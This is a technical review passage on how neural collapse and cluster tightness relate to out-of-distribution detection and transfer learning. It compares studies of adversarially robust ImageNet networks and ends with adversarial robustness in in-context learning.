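Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to get both loose and tight clusters from one network. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a loss term that pushes each image's representation away from its nearest neighbour. This keeps the clusters loose in the encoder, the main part of the network. They placed a projector between the encoder and the classifier. Its two layers are fixed to simplex matrices and tighten the clusters again.

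Linear classifiers trained on the encoder of a VGG17 had an average error of 41.9% across eight new datasets, compared with 66.4% for those trained on its projector. The projector clustered classes more tightly, with an NC1 of 0.39 compared with 2.18 for the encoder (lower means tighter). However, the projector was better at detecting images that belonged to none of the 100 training classes. When the network was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones using the projector and 88% using the encoder.

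Comparing the encoder with the projector mixes the effect of tightness with that of depth, since the projector can only lose information that the encoder had. Comparing complete networks gives a less consistent result. The method lowered transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17 and from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet-18, but left it at about 52.6% for a small vision transformer. Much of the VGG17 gain may come from group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in a batch. When Harun and colleagues used batch normalisation instead, the clusters became tighter and the error rose to 52.0%, but normalisation could affect transfer in ways unrelated to clustering.

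A more recent approach, described in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adds a small simplex-based step between its frozen features and a new classifier. The paper cites a 2023 finding that partly preventing collapse during pretraining improves transfer, and applies the same idea after pretraining by stopping the added step's training early, based on the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them. Because this step uses the new task's labels, it forms the clusters that task needs.

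### Robust networks and new tasks

Adversarial training changes both the clusters and the features, so transfer from robust networks is a useful test of which matters. Robust networks are less accurate on their source task, and until 2020 most evidence suggested that more accurate ImageNet networks also transfer better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust networks nevertheless matched or beat standard ones on 12 datasets. With frozen features, average accuracy was 73.6% for robust networks and 68.5% for standard ones. With full fine-tuning, the averages were 87.3% and 86.6%. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in pictures.

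Terzi, Achille and colleagues got more mixed results in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021). The table compares the two studies' results, in percent, for linear classifiers on frozen ImageNet features.

| New task | Salman: standard | Salman: robust | Terzi: standard | Terzi: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
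| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 33.8 |
| Car models | 44.5 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 40.5 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 95.5 | 93.2 |

The strength of the attack used in training probably explains much of the disagreement. Terzi and colleagues set ε, the maximum overall length of the change to an image, to 3 throughout, while Salman and colleagues chose the best ε for each dataset. The best values were 3 for CIFAR10 and 1 for CIFAR100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. A network that is insensitive to all changes smaller than ε is also insensitive to real differences that small, such as in the shape of a headlight. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR10's resolution and enlarged them again, which removes such details, accuracy varied with ε almost as it did for CIFAR10.

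In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) tested transfer with small training sets by fine-tuning the last three blocks of two ResNet-50s, one standard (76.1% accuracy on ImageNet) and one robust at ε = 3 (57.9%). With 100 labelled house numbers from SVHN, the robust network reached 37.9% accuracy and the standard one 23.5%. With 12,800 labelled images, the gap narrowed to 4.2 points (92.9% against 88.7%). On CIFAR10, which resembles ImageNet more, the gap with 100 images was only about three points.

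Not every study found that robust networks were more accurate on unaltered images. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ImageNet networks for CIFAR10, the standard network reached 90.5% and the robust one 88.3%. Utrera and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of attack used in training, since Shafahi and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change rather than the total size of the change across the image.

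The baselines also differ considerably. A linear classifier on a standard ImageNet network labelled 81.3% of CIFAR10 images correctly in Salman et al., 84.7% in Terzi et al., 90.5% in Shafahi et al. and 92.4% in Kornblith et al. The largest advantages for robust networks thus come from comparisons with the weakest baselines. The best robust result, 95.5%, is still higher than all four baselines, by about three points over the strongest and fourteen over the weakest.

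### Looser clusters or different features?

Clustering could explain why robust networks transfer better. They form looser clusters on new images, and looser source clusters are associated with better transfer. Consistent with this, Terzi and colleagues found that classes overlapped more as ε increased, but their only evidence is t-SNE plots.

However, the pattern across datasets doesn't fit well with the idea that robust networks transfer well only because their clusters are looser. When Kornblith and colleagues loosened clusters by lowering the temperature from 0.08 to 0.01, accuracy rose by 37 points on car models and by 4 points on CIFAR10. In experiments by Terzi and colleagues, robust training at ε = 3 raised accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR10 but lowered it by almost 10 on car models. If looser clusters were the only cause, robust networks should have gained most on the tasks with the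 finest distinctions. Looser clusters might still explain part of the gains that Salman and colleagues found on cars and aircraft with small ε.

Alternatively, robust networks may have features better suited to some new tasks. Terzi and colleagues argue that robust networks keep details that were irrelevant to their original classes, because one can reconstruct a picture from its robust representation even if the picture comes from an unfamiliar dataset. By their own analysis, however, adversarial training reduces the information about the picture that the network effectively uses, meaning the part that would survive small random changes to its weights. A robust network ignores fine patterns and keeps coarse ones in a form that a linear classifier can use. That should help with house numbers and small pictures and hurt with aircraft models, which roughly matches the experimental results.

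Utrera and colleagues propose that the coarse features are mainly shapes rather than textures. Their robust network reached 83.7% accuracy on pictures reduced to low resolution, compared with 79.1% for the standard one. A preference for shape can't be the whole reason robust networks transfer better, because Salman and colleagues found that they also transferred better than networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, where texture doesn't reveal the class.

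Better features can also produce tighter clusters of the new classes. Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned the robust and standard networks on 3,200 CIFAR10 images, then estimated which training image most influenced the prediction for each test image. That training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The most influential image is the nearest neighbour by a certain measure of similarity, so the robust network evidently grouped the new classes better by that measure. On this account, clustering of the new classes is as much a result of suitable features as a cause of good transfer.

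Researchers could separate the two explanations by training standard and robust networks at several temperatures and comparing pairs with equal class separation. If the robust networks still did better on CIFAR10, looser clusters could not be the reason.

### Robustness on the new task

A new classifier trained on a robust network's frozen features can also inherit some of the network's resistance to attacks. Shafahi and colleagues found that the amount depends on how similar the two tasks are. They divided CIFAR100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust network on one set. A new classifier on its frozen features labelled 25.2% of attacked images correctly for the same 50 classes and 15.9% for the other 50. They also trained a new CIFAR10 classifier on the features of a robust ImageNet network. The ImageNet network had about 27% robust accuracy, and the new classifier had 22.7%.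 The equivalent classifiers on standard networks scored almost zero.

Newer models follow a similar pattern. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNet-based models trained with and without labels, and found that the models most vulnerable to attack on ImageNet were generally also the most vulnerable after linear probing on new tasks. For MoCoV3, one of the more robust self-supervised models, attacks tailored to each image lowered performance by 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks. Someone choosing a pretrained model can use its robustness on ImageNet as a guide to its robustness on new tasks.

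The same question arises for language models, which often adapt to a new task without retraining by reading a few solved examples in their input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer whose tasks are to tell apart bell-shaped clouds of points. After adversarial pretraining, the model resists attacks on tasks it has never encountered, even though its weights stay fixed and the solved examples are unaltered. Ordinary pretraining cannot reach the best possible robustness, however many tasks and examples it includes. The classes are clusters by construction under both kinds of pretraining, so the difference in robustness must come from what the model learned to do with them.
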